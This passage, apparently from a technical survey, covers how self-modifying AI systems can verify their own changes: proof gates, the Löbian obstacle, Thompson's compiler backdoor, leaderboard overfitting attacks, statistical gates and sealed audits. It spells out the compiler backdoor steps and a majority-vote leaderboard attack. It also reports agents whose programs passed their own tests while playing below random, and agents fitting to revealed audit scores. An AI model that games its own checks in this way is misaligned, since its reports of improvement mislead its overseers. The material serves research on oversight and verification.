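Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is the time the proof search takes. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the time that depends on its length. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need roughly 3,000 years to run that program for a single step. A better initial division of time among programs would help. The machine could also in principle speed up its own searcher,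 but it would first have to find the proof required for that change.

The axioms are also hard to write for most tasks people care about. A language model that edits its own weights to get better at maths would need a formula for its expected accuracy on problems it hasn't seen, and a proof of how changing billions of weights affects that accuracy. The coding agent in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* is named after the Gödel machine and also rewrites its own code, but it relies on measured performance on programming tasks instead of proof.

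### Improvements that a proof gate misses

Moser and colleagues explain why a proof gate misses infinitely many true improvements even when its proof rules are sound. A program could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can list every true improvement. Their main example of a proof gate is the Gödel machine.

For example, the earlier score rewards a program for eventually printing 1. Under that score, a candidate that prints 1 immediately improves on an incumbent exactly when the incumbent never prints 1.

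If a sound proof gate accepted every true improvement, anyone could find out whether a given program ever prints 1 by running it while searching for a proof that the candidate improves on it. If the program prints 1, the run will show it. If it never does, the candidate is an improvement, and the search will eventually find a proof. But Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can settle this question for every program. So for some incumbents, the change is an improvement but no acceptable proof of it exists. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because programmers could add any finite number to it as a list of exceptions.

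The incumbent causes the difficulty in this example, because proving the improvement requires proving that the incumbent will never print 1, however long it runs. If the incumbent is known to stop and print 0, the run of any candidate that prints 1 is itself a proof of improvement, so the gate need not miss any such candidate. For more complex scores, such as whether a program gives the right answer on every possible input, the candidate can be just as hard to reason about.

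Schmidhuber accepted this limit from the start and argued that it was no cause for worry, since people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems too quick, because people accept most software changes after the new version does well in trials, and a strict proof requirement rejects every improvement that only trials support. He is more convincing when he says that theorems about infinite ranges of programs matter little to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime. Such a machine will more often miss an improvement because the proof is too long to find than because no proof exists, and he acknowledges that limit too.

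### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proof rules

A self-modifying system will eventually propose changes to the test that its changes must pass, or propose replacing itself with a successor that contains such a test. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that relies on proof has surprising difficulty approving such successors.

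Let T be the theory in which the system writes its proofs, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The system considers a successor that runs faster but keeps the same gate and the same T. The natural argument for approving it has two steps and a conclusion:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
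2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will be safe.

The system can prove the first step by inspecting the successor's code. But its own gate also accepts only proofs in T, so T has to prove the second step. That step implies that T never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove the second step.

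Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, also rules out using the second step only for statements about safety. A theory can prove "if this theory proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

Gödel's theorem gives a short derivation. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Adding "S is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger theory that can prove that T does not prove S. This is the same as proving that adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Therefore "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

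Let S be the statement "this action is safe". If T could prove in advance, for every action, that a proof of safety guarantees safety, then T would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle blocks only the inference that a successor will be right because it will have a proof. The system can still approve a faster sorting routine by proving directly that the routine sorts correctly. It needs the blocked inference when it can't predict the successor's particular decisions, which is normal when the successor is more capable.

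*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that the Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Its target theorem compares a rewrite with carrying on, which includes whatever the present gate may accept later. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that a hidden contradiction will later let it "prove" that any action is justified, and that it will then happen to choose the best one. It therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. This difficulty may not arise in every case. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best strategy is to press a lever forever. Any delay reduces reward, so the machine may be able to prove that it should start pressing without predicting what it would accept later.

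Making self-trust an axiom doesn't help, because T then becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what goes wrong with the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. In each round it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. If it trusts its later self, it can argue that in the next round it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that waiting is fine, since the goal is met either way. The same argument works in every round, so the agent never presses the button.

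This validation is circular even though it involves no test file. Each version approves waiting because the next version will have approved it, and no version has to check that the button was pressed. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. The incompleteness that stops the agent from approving good successors also prevents this mistake.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

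The simplest repair, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses a descending series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is ZFC plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and each later theory adds the same kind of axiom about the one before it. An agent that starts with T₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. After seven rewrites, each to a weaker theory, the agent can't approve another by this method.

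Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that runs in the other direction, so each theory can prove the next one reliable and the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. These proofs of reliability cover only statements that something holds at every step, where a computation can check each step. An example is "The system never deletes the log." An agent cannot rely on its successor's proof that "somebody eventually presses the button", because that statement does not have the required form. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can take this form if later rewards count for less and a program can calculate all the quantities.

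Another way is to assume stronger axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) did this in working software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. They used HOL4, one of several widely used proof assistants based on higher-order logic (HOL). They worked with two copies of the logic, an outer one in which they wrote proofs and an inner one represented as a mathematical object within the outer one. They wanted a rule that any statement provable in the inner logic holds in the outer logic.

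Fallenstein and Kumar built on an earlier result that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. They then constructed one model that mirrors the outer logic. For each statement, their software proves that the inner copy means the same in this model as the original means in the outer logic. For the successor function on whole numbers, for example, it proves that the inner term for "the number after x" stands for the number after x. A proof in the inner logic therefore establishes the original statement.

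Building the model requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove its existence. The inner logic doesn't assume that such a cardinal exists, so it can't repeat the argument for a further copy inside itself. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals and use a technique called model polymorphism to let a system use such reasoning through several replacements. The system has no proof of these assumptions, though many set theorists are comfortable with them.

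MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, wanted an implementation. Hardly anyone had tried to model a verification system inside itself, so theorists could easily misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The theory had not revealed the most important difficulty, which came from how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once. The software provides a method of reasoning about self-replacing systems, and the next goal was to build toy agents that use it.

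More recent work replaces proof with probability, so an agent approves a successor because it expects good results, without the certainty of a proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents who reason probabilistically, though he gave no positive result. Using probability doesn't automatically solve the problem, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system ran into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

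### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Engineers can also avoid the obstacle by requiring a weaker proof. The Milawa theorem prover, which Jared Davis described in his dissertation *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), replaces its own proof checker several times and must first prove a property of each replacement.

Milawa starts with a kernel, a small program that accepts only the most basic steps of logic, so its proofs are extremely long. Even going from "A or B" to "B or A" requires an extra line, "not A or A", and a rule that combines the two lines. A more convenient checker would allow the swap in a single step. Before the kernel installs such a checker, the user has to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a formula, that formula can also be proved using only the basic steps.

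Once the old checker verifies this proof, the new one takes over, and the proof for the next checker can use the more convenient steps. There are eleven levels of checker, starting from the basic rules. Later levels add ways to split a problem into cases and to rewrite terms, and the top level adds induction and other high-level methods. Without the intermediate levels, the proofs needed for the top level would be far too long to check in practice.

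Löb's theorem does not block this, because Milawa only has to prove that every theorem the new checker accepts also has a proof under the old rules. It never has to prove that its own rules are true. If the old rules are sound, so is the new checker. The new checker can't prove anything that the old one couldn't prove in principle, but it allows much shorter proofs. A system can use this method to speed up its own proof checker safely, but not to justify stronger axioms.

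The whole series of proof checkers still depends on the kernel. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen verified the kernel with a different prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp code implement it correctly. They then combined these results with a proof that Jitawa, the program that runs the Lisp code, is correct down to the machine code that the processor runs. Their final theorem states that Milawa, when it runs on Jitawa, never reports a false statement as proved.

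Anyone relying on the theorem still has to trust several things. HOL4 has to be sound, and the mathematical description of the processor has to match the real chip. The operating system has to load and run the program correctly. People also have to read the theorem and agree that it expresses what they mean by soundness. Davis and Myreen replaced trust in a large, complicated prover with trust in these things, most of which many other projects also rely on and test.

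### Thompson's compiler

Although people can read 1,700 lines of Lisp, there is a classic reason to continue the proof down to machine code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave it in his Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which the machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next.

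Thompson began with a harmless case. In C, the symbol `\v` stands for a control character whose code is 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source code and builds a new binary. The programmer can then change the source so that it defines `\v` simply as `\v`. The new binary translates that `\v` to 11 when it compiles the changed source, so every later version of the binary also contains the number. Reading the source would no longer reveal it.

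A fault can survive in the same way. Thompson's version goes as follows:

1. An attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first recognises the Unix login program and gives it a secret extra password. The second recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into whatever it builds.
2. The attacker builds a binary from this source and installs it as the official compiler.
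3. The attacker restores the original, clean source.

From then on, anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong. But the corrupted binary puts both pieces back whenever it compiles the clean compiler source, and it adds the secret password whenever it compiles the login program.

Rebuilding the compiler and checking that it reproduces itself doesn't expose the problem, because the corrupted compiler copies its fault exactly and so passes the check just as a clean one would. Zenil and colleagues saw the same perfect internal agreement in their failing closed loop. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code that they did not totally create themselves, which, taken literally, would rule out nearly all computing.

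### A second, independent compiler

David A. Wheeler gave a more practical answer in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Call the suspect compiler A. Its owner says that A came from a certain source by building itself. The check needs another compiler, T, from somewhere else:

1. Use T to build a compiler X from A's source.
2. Use X to build a compiler Y from the same source.
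3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will usually look quite different from A because T translates code in its own way. But if T translated the source correctly, X behaves as the source specifies, and so does A if it hasn't been tampered with. X and A should therefore produce identical results when they translate the same source. If A contains Thompson's code, X's output, Y, will lack it and the comparison will fail.

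Wheeler proved that a match shows that A corresponds to its source, under certain assumptions. T must translate this particular source correctly and must not insert the same attack, though it may have other bugs or even contain an attack aimed at another program. The source must be in a form of the language that T can handle. Building must also be repeatable, so that the same source always yields the same bits. A compiler that writes the date into its output would fail the comparison even if there were no attack. The machine and the comparison program used for the check must also be trustworthy.

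A match shows that the source describes the program people are running, so reading the source is useful again. It doesn't show that the source is good. If the secret password is written openly in the source, A and Y will both contain it and will still match exactly. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is a large, widely used C compiler, and a small Lisp compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

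T only has to be free of the particular fault in question, which is much easier to believe if T has a separate history from A. It can be a worse compiler than A in other ways. An attacker trying to defeat several such checks would have to corrupt every compiler that the checkers might choose. The argument would be considerably weaker if one AI system had written both A and T, because they might then share a fault that nobody planned.

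### The trusted core

Designers of proof assistants have long reduced the amount of code they must trust by passing every inference through a small kernel. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts that prover's kernel at about 400 lines of code. The rest of the prover can contain elaborate search methods. Bugs there may stop it from finding a proof, but they can't turn a false statement into a theorem as long as the kernel works.

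A small kernel is also easier to verify. Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed though imperfect model of its own core, leaving out the rules for making new definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, and showed that a version of the kernel in the programming language CakeML correctly implements the logic. Such proofs can expose mistakes in a kernel, but they can't be the only reason to trust it, because if HOL Light could prove false statements, it could also prove that it was sound. A second prover helps in the same way as Wheeler's second compiler, because a mistake would have to occur in both to go unnoticed.

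For a self-modifying AI system, this suggests keeping the checker, its axioms and the statement to be proved outside the part the system can freely rewrite. The system can change everything else as often as needed, provided each change comes with a proof. These protected parts can change too, but the safe method depends on the kind of change. If a new checker only confirms the same theorems faster, the old checker can verify it, as in Milawa. If a change adds axioms or alters what counts as an improvement, the old checker can't confirm that the change is right, so somebody has to judge it on other grounds.

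The core has to assume little as well as be short. A single line that says "the game carries out every paddle command at once" is easy to read but false when the game has sticky actions. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment and defend it mainly for reasoning about source code. An AI system could therefore require a proof that a change leaves the gate and its access permissions intact, and use measurements to check whether the change improves its performance on its task.

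## Statistical tests and the cost of reusing them

Measured performance comes from a limited number of trials, so luck always affects it. Suppose a system proposes 100 candidates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 100 tasks with independent results. Most candidates score within five points of 50%. But the gate selects the best of the 100, whose expected score is about 62%, and that candidate's expected score on new tasks is only 50%.

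A larger test shrinks this effect. With 10,000 tasks, the expected best score is only about 51%. If someone fixes the list of k candidates before seeing any results, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any of their scores on n tasks is wrong by more than ε:

chance of a misleading score ≤ 2k·e^(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 tasks and a million candidates, the probability that all the scores are within three points of their true values is at least about 97%. This guarantee no longer applies once the system uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, as self-modifying systems normally do.

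### How scores leak into later proposals

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle. Participants submit answers to questions whose correct answers the organiser keeps secret, and the leaderboard shows their scores. With 100 yes-or-no questions, the attack goes as follows:

1. Submit 100 sets of random answers and note the scores.
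2. Discard every set that scores below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining sets, and submit the result.

The remaining sets are right about 54% of the time on average, because the attacker kept the lucky ones. Their errors are largely independent, so a majority vote among them scores about 71%. With 1,000 random sets, the majority vote scores about 96%, compared with about 66% for the best single set. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and will get 50% on new questions.

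Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random answers, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The final submission beat chance on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000. In general, k submissions inflate the score on n questions by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 10,000 questions, about 500 submissions are enough to produce a false gain of five points.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine, with 10,000 training examples and a "holdout" set of 10,000 more for checking. Each example had 10,000 numerical features and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.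 It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%.

An agent does much the same when it keeps every small edit that seemed to raise its benchmark score and builds the next version from them. It didn't write the benchmark and may never have read it, but repeated use makes the test partly circular because the agent learns something about those particular tasks from its scores. A candidate can then pass because it fits accidental features of the test, and its score will overstate how good it is.

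### Four ways to limit the leak

The simplest remedy is for the gate to draw new tasks for each candidate after the system has finished designing it, so that ordinary statistics apply. This is easy if the tasks are games of Breakout, but hard if they are laboratory experiments or problems that people have to write. Dividing a fixed set of tasks among the candidates doesn't help much. If a gate splits 10,000 tasks among 100 candidates, each gets 100 tasks, and chance again moves a typical score by about five points.

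Dwork and colleagues offer a reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout. The system can study the training set freely, while a separate program guards the holdout set. For each candidate, that program does the following:

1. It calculates the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the training score, which the system already knows.
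3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy, so the system can't gradually fit its candidates to those examples. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out.

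The guarantee requires a lot of holdout data at realistic sizes. For 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires nearly 7 million examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings and 10,000 examples in their experiment on random labels. The reported accuracy still stayed within about four points of the true accuracy, but the proof doesn't cover those settings.

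Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of five points, a participant can improve the published score only about 20 times, however many submissions they make, so the leaderboard reveals little about the hidden answers. For k submissions scored against n hidden answers, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The Ladder gives no estimate for candidates that don't beat the previous best by the margin.

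A participant with several accounts can get around this by collecting information through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A system that runs many proposers in parallel should therefore have them share a single Ladder.

A gate can also restrict its feedback to one bit, accept or reject, as Guo and colleagues do. Dwork and colleagues analyse a version called SparseValidate, which limits both how many questions can be asked and how many answers can be of one kind. For any fixed sequence of past verdicts, the next candidate is fixed too, so ordinary statistics apply to it. The chance of being misled is therefore multiplied by at most the number of possible sequences.

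Suppose 1,000 candidates take the test, and the gate's owner wants 95% confidence that no score is more than five points too high. About 2,000 tasks are enough if the candidates are fixed in advance. If each candidate may depend on earlier verdicts but the gate can accept at most 20, about 21,000 tasks are enough. Without a limit on acceptances, the same argument gives about 140,000 tasks, even though each verdict reveals only one bit.

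| Procedure | What the proposer learns | How many candidates n test tasks can safely judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same tasks | Every score | Roughly in proportion to n under the majority attack |
| Fresh tasks each time | Every score | In proportion to n, counting all the tasks drawn |
| Thresholdout | Usually just a confirmation of the training score | Exponentially many, if the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n² |
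| Ladder | A new best score after a clear gain | Exponentially many, for the best score only |
| Accept or reject | One bit | Exponentially many, for a fixed number of acceptances |

These procedures achieve the exponential figures by withholding most of the information. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions from an adversary who adapts each one to earlier answers.

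### Evidence from benchmarks that people reused for years

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and retested a wide range of published models.

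Accuracy on the new tests was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and models that scored higher on the old test lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model tested fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test, later models should have improved less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images collected, accuracy almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores.

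Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) emphasises that the models resemble one another, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines the number of possible answers, which matters because a random guess among a thousand kinds of object reveals less about the correct answers than a random yes or no.

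Only some of these reasons carry over to automated search. Successive versions of one agent may also be very similar, and a gate can apply the Ladder rule deliberately. But researchers reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, whereas an automated loop can try thousands of candidates on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. It can also use every score to guide the next edit, which is closer to the majority attack than to ordinary research. The image classification result is therefore good evidence that a large test can stay reliable when reused, but only weak evidence that a small one will do so under intensive search. The next section covers more direct evidence from a controlled experiment on revealing audit scores to an agent.

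### Spending an error budget

If a gate tests each change at the usual 5% level, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 useless changes is over 99%, even with fresh data for every test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits this risk over the whole series of changes. The gate requires statistical evidence that the changed system outperforms the current one on a stated measure, rather than the proof of improvement that a Gödel machine requires.

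The gate starts with a total allowance for error, say 5%, and gives the kth test a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of accepting a change that is no improvement, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most 5%, however many tests are run. If the measure stays the same, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that performance on it never falls.

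This holds even when proposals depend on earlier results, as long as the evidence for each test is valid given everything that came before. The gate has to freeze the candidate, choose the test and reserve that test's share of the allowance before it receives any of the test's results. Failed and interrupted tests also use their shares, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

Wu and colleagues also let the gate check results as they arrive, with a test that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one imaginary coin and stakes half of its money on each task. If only the candidate succeeds, the money grows by half. If only the incumbent succeeds, the money halves, and if both succeed or both fail, it stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. With α at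 2.5%, the gate accepts the candidate once it has 40 coins, which it can reach with ten wins in a row. By the tenth test, the target is 2,200 coins, or nineteen wins in a row.

Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. For an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of five points, a simple fixed-size test needs about 8,100 paired trials on the first attempt and about 23,000 on the thousandth. Halving the gain quadruples the number of trials needed. Wu and colleagues show that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the gate can't collect stronger evidence as the shares shrink. Scrivens's calculation about a million rounds describes a similar decline.

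The experimental results are mixed. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had the system adjust a numerical integration program over 40 rounds, and repeated this 2,000 times. A gate that relied on a quick check with eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The budgeted gate accepted no such changes in any run and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about nine times the resources. An ordinary 5% significance test of each change also accepted no such changes, did very slightly better and used fewer resources than the budgeted gate.

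In four synthetic settings, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes, so final performance was lower. The reason to use a lifetime budget is therefore its guarantee, which matters most where a single bad change would do serious harm.

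Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a real image classifier. In each of two rounds, the system trained three versions with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and picked one using a development set. The gate then compared the chosen version with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

| Round | Gain on the development set | Gain on the confirmation draws | Verdict | Gain on untouched audit images |
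|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | Accept | 11.99 points |
| 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | Reject | 0.04 points |

The small gain in the second round disappeared on separate data, as expected if it was selected partly by luck. Two rounds are too few to show how often this happens. Both confirmations drew on the same pool of about 50,000 images, so the certificate covers accuracy only on that pool, and a much longer series of rounds could gradually overfit to it. An earlier version of the work reported more learning results, several of which Wu and colleagues no longer count as certified.

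A change can also alter the conditions under which later changes are tested. Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the same kind of shrinking budget and adds a correction for this effect. According to the paper, nobody has proved the combination safe when the system proposes its own edits, although the separate statistical parts are well established.

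### A lower bound on gain and an upper bound on damage

An average score can hide that a change fixes some tasks and breaks others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, treat the two effects separately. A harness is everything around a language model that makes it an agent, such as its prompts, code and tools. The system they study rewrites its harness while the model stays fixed.

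Let Z be the share of tasks on which the incumbent fails. Let L be the candidate's improvement on those tasks, expressed as a contribution to the overall score, and let D be the average size of its changes, up or down, on the tasks where the incumbent succeeds. In the worst case all of those changes are losses, so

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D.

Suppose the incumbent fails on 40% of tasks, and the candidate raises success on them by 30 percentage points. That adds 12 points to the overall score. If performance on the other 60% of tasks changes by 10 points on average, that lowers the overall score by at most 6 points, so the net gain is at least 6.

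A gate can only estimate these quantities. Cai and colleagues' "Two-Gate" rule requires the estimated improvement to exceed one threshold and the estimated change elsewhere to stay below another. It also requires the guaranteed gain to remain positive after subtracting the possible measurement errors. If each estimate in the example could be wrong by 2 points, the guaranteed gain falls from 6 points to about 2.6, and the candidate still passes. The guaranteed gains add up over a series of accepted changes, as long as the error bounds hold at every step.

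The bounds depend on keeping the evaluation material separate from the material the system uses to generate changes. A repair designed around a particular failure will probably fix that failure, but this is little evidence that it will work on similar tasks the system hasn't seen. Cai and colleagues also require new reference data after each accepted change. The new version succeeds and fails on different tasks than the previous one, so the old records no longer show what the next change could break.

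The Two-Gate rule stops working long before performance is perfect. If an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, it can gain at most 5 points. A gate that allows an average change of 10 points on the tasks it already solves must allow for a possible loss of 9.5 points overall, so the rule rejects even a candidate that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues' alternative rule subtracts each candidate's measured losses, plus an allowance for error, so it can approve further gains. But smaller gains require more precise measurement. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score doubles the lower limit on the number of trials any method needs. For the same halving, their procedure needs about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task, or about sixteen times as many trials.

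The experiment used DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, with separate tasks for validation and for a final audit. Three ways of generating changes produced 288 outputs. Depending on the method, 26% to 39% of the outputs appeared to meet the targets for improvement and for limiting damage on the audit tasks, though with wide margins of error. The gate had approved only two of the 288.

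For example, the gate rejected one change whose estimated improvement on 48 validation tasks was 14.6 points, far above the 5 required, because the lower end of the margin of error was only 3.8. Further runs on the audit tasks supported an improvement of at least 5.5 points on those tasks. The change was good, but the validation tasks provided too little evidence for the gate to accept it.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

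All of these guarantees concern the score on a stated set or distribution of tasks. Wu and colleagues say that no error budget can correct for a wrong objective, contaminated test data or an altered evaluator. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that repeating a noisy, independent check and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer but doesn't change the set of tasks that the checker accepts. Lu also requires a separately justified allowance for differences between the test and real use before a better score counts as evidence of real improvement.

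Part of the guarantee still holds if someone can put a bound on how far the score departs from what people want. Suppose the two never differ by more than 2 points on any outcome. A true gain of 5 points in the average score then means a gain of at least 1 point in what people want, because the score could be 2 points too high for the candidate and 2 points too low for the incumbent. The bound has to come from knowledge of the task or from a different kind of measurement, because it can't be worked out from the scores alone. Faulty benchmarks show that people often get this bound wrong.

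Suppose a Breakout gate draws a million fresh test balls, all of which fall straight down. A candidate that returns 99% of them will easily pass against an incumbent that returns 95%, even if it misses every bounce that the incumbent could return. Drawing more straight balls makes the 4-point gain more certain, but the gate can't detect the loss unless it also tests bounces.

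## Controlled experiments on systems that judge their own changes

Researchers can find out what a system's own tests miss only by measuring target performance separately and hiding the result from the system. Several groups have done this with game-playing agents, maths models and code models. Self-judgement helped in some of their experiments and ruined the system in others.

### Agents that write their own Atari tests

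The Breakout example comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave language models ten rounds to improve a weak starting program and its tests. The researchers judged the final program by its average score over 30 complete games with hidden conditions such as sticky actions.

Their most striking result is that 15 of the 35 final programs scored below random play, but six of those were Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21, only slightly below the random-play average of −20.7. In the other four games, 9 of 28 programs scored below random play, some of them far below. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 0, against about 68 for random play, though it scored 1.00 out of 1 on its own tests.

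Programs that beat random play often played poorly too. The best Breakout program averaged 19.1, compared with 30.5 for a human player, but it scored 1.00 on its own tests. No Seaquest program averaged more than 110, compared with about 42,000 for a human.

Some agents never found a good program, although their programs got nearly full marks on the agents' own tests. Others found a good program and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached an average score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, its programs passed almost all of its own tests.

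### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues compared this unprotected loop with five restrained versions:

- The agent may edit its tests only to make them stricter.
- The candidate has to beat a trivial program on a check that the agent wrote.
- The agent's own tests act as a gate, and the system restores the previous program and tests whenever a candidate fails.
- A sealed audit acts as the gate, with the same rollback.
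- The same audit acts as the gate, but the agent also sees the audit scores after a rejection.

For the sealed audit, which they call SEAL, Guo and colleagues fix a set of hidden games in advance, separate from the agent's own tests and from the final evaluation. In each round, the incumbent and the candidate both play these games. The gate accepts the candidate unless its average score is clearly lower than the incumbent's, and the agent learns only the verdict. This SEAL is unrelated to the language-model method of the same name.

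The table gives the average final score on Breakout over three runs.

| Model | Unprotected | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
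| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Restricting how the agent could edit its tests helped little. Requiring stricter tests lowered the average for four of the six models, and so did requiring a win over a trivial program. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test only the situations its program already handles, and beating a trivial program doesn't show that a candidate is as good as the incumbent.

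The sealed audit did best, or tied for best, with every model. But three runs are few, and the results varied widely. For Gemini-3-Flash, the reported spread is narrow enough that the worst sealed run must have beaten the best unprotected one. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the best and worst sealed runs were 52 points apart, and at least one unprotected run beat at least one sealed run.

Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five models and left the sixth unchanged. The direction fits the theory about leaks, but most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Ten rounds also produce at most ten scores, far fewer than the majority attack on a leaderboard needs. If the effect is real, it may come from agents using the audit score to choose their next edits, and a longer loop would give them more chances to do so.

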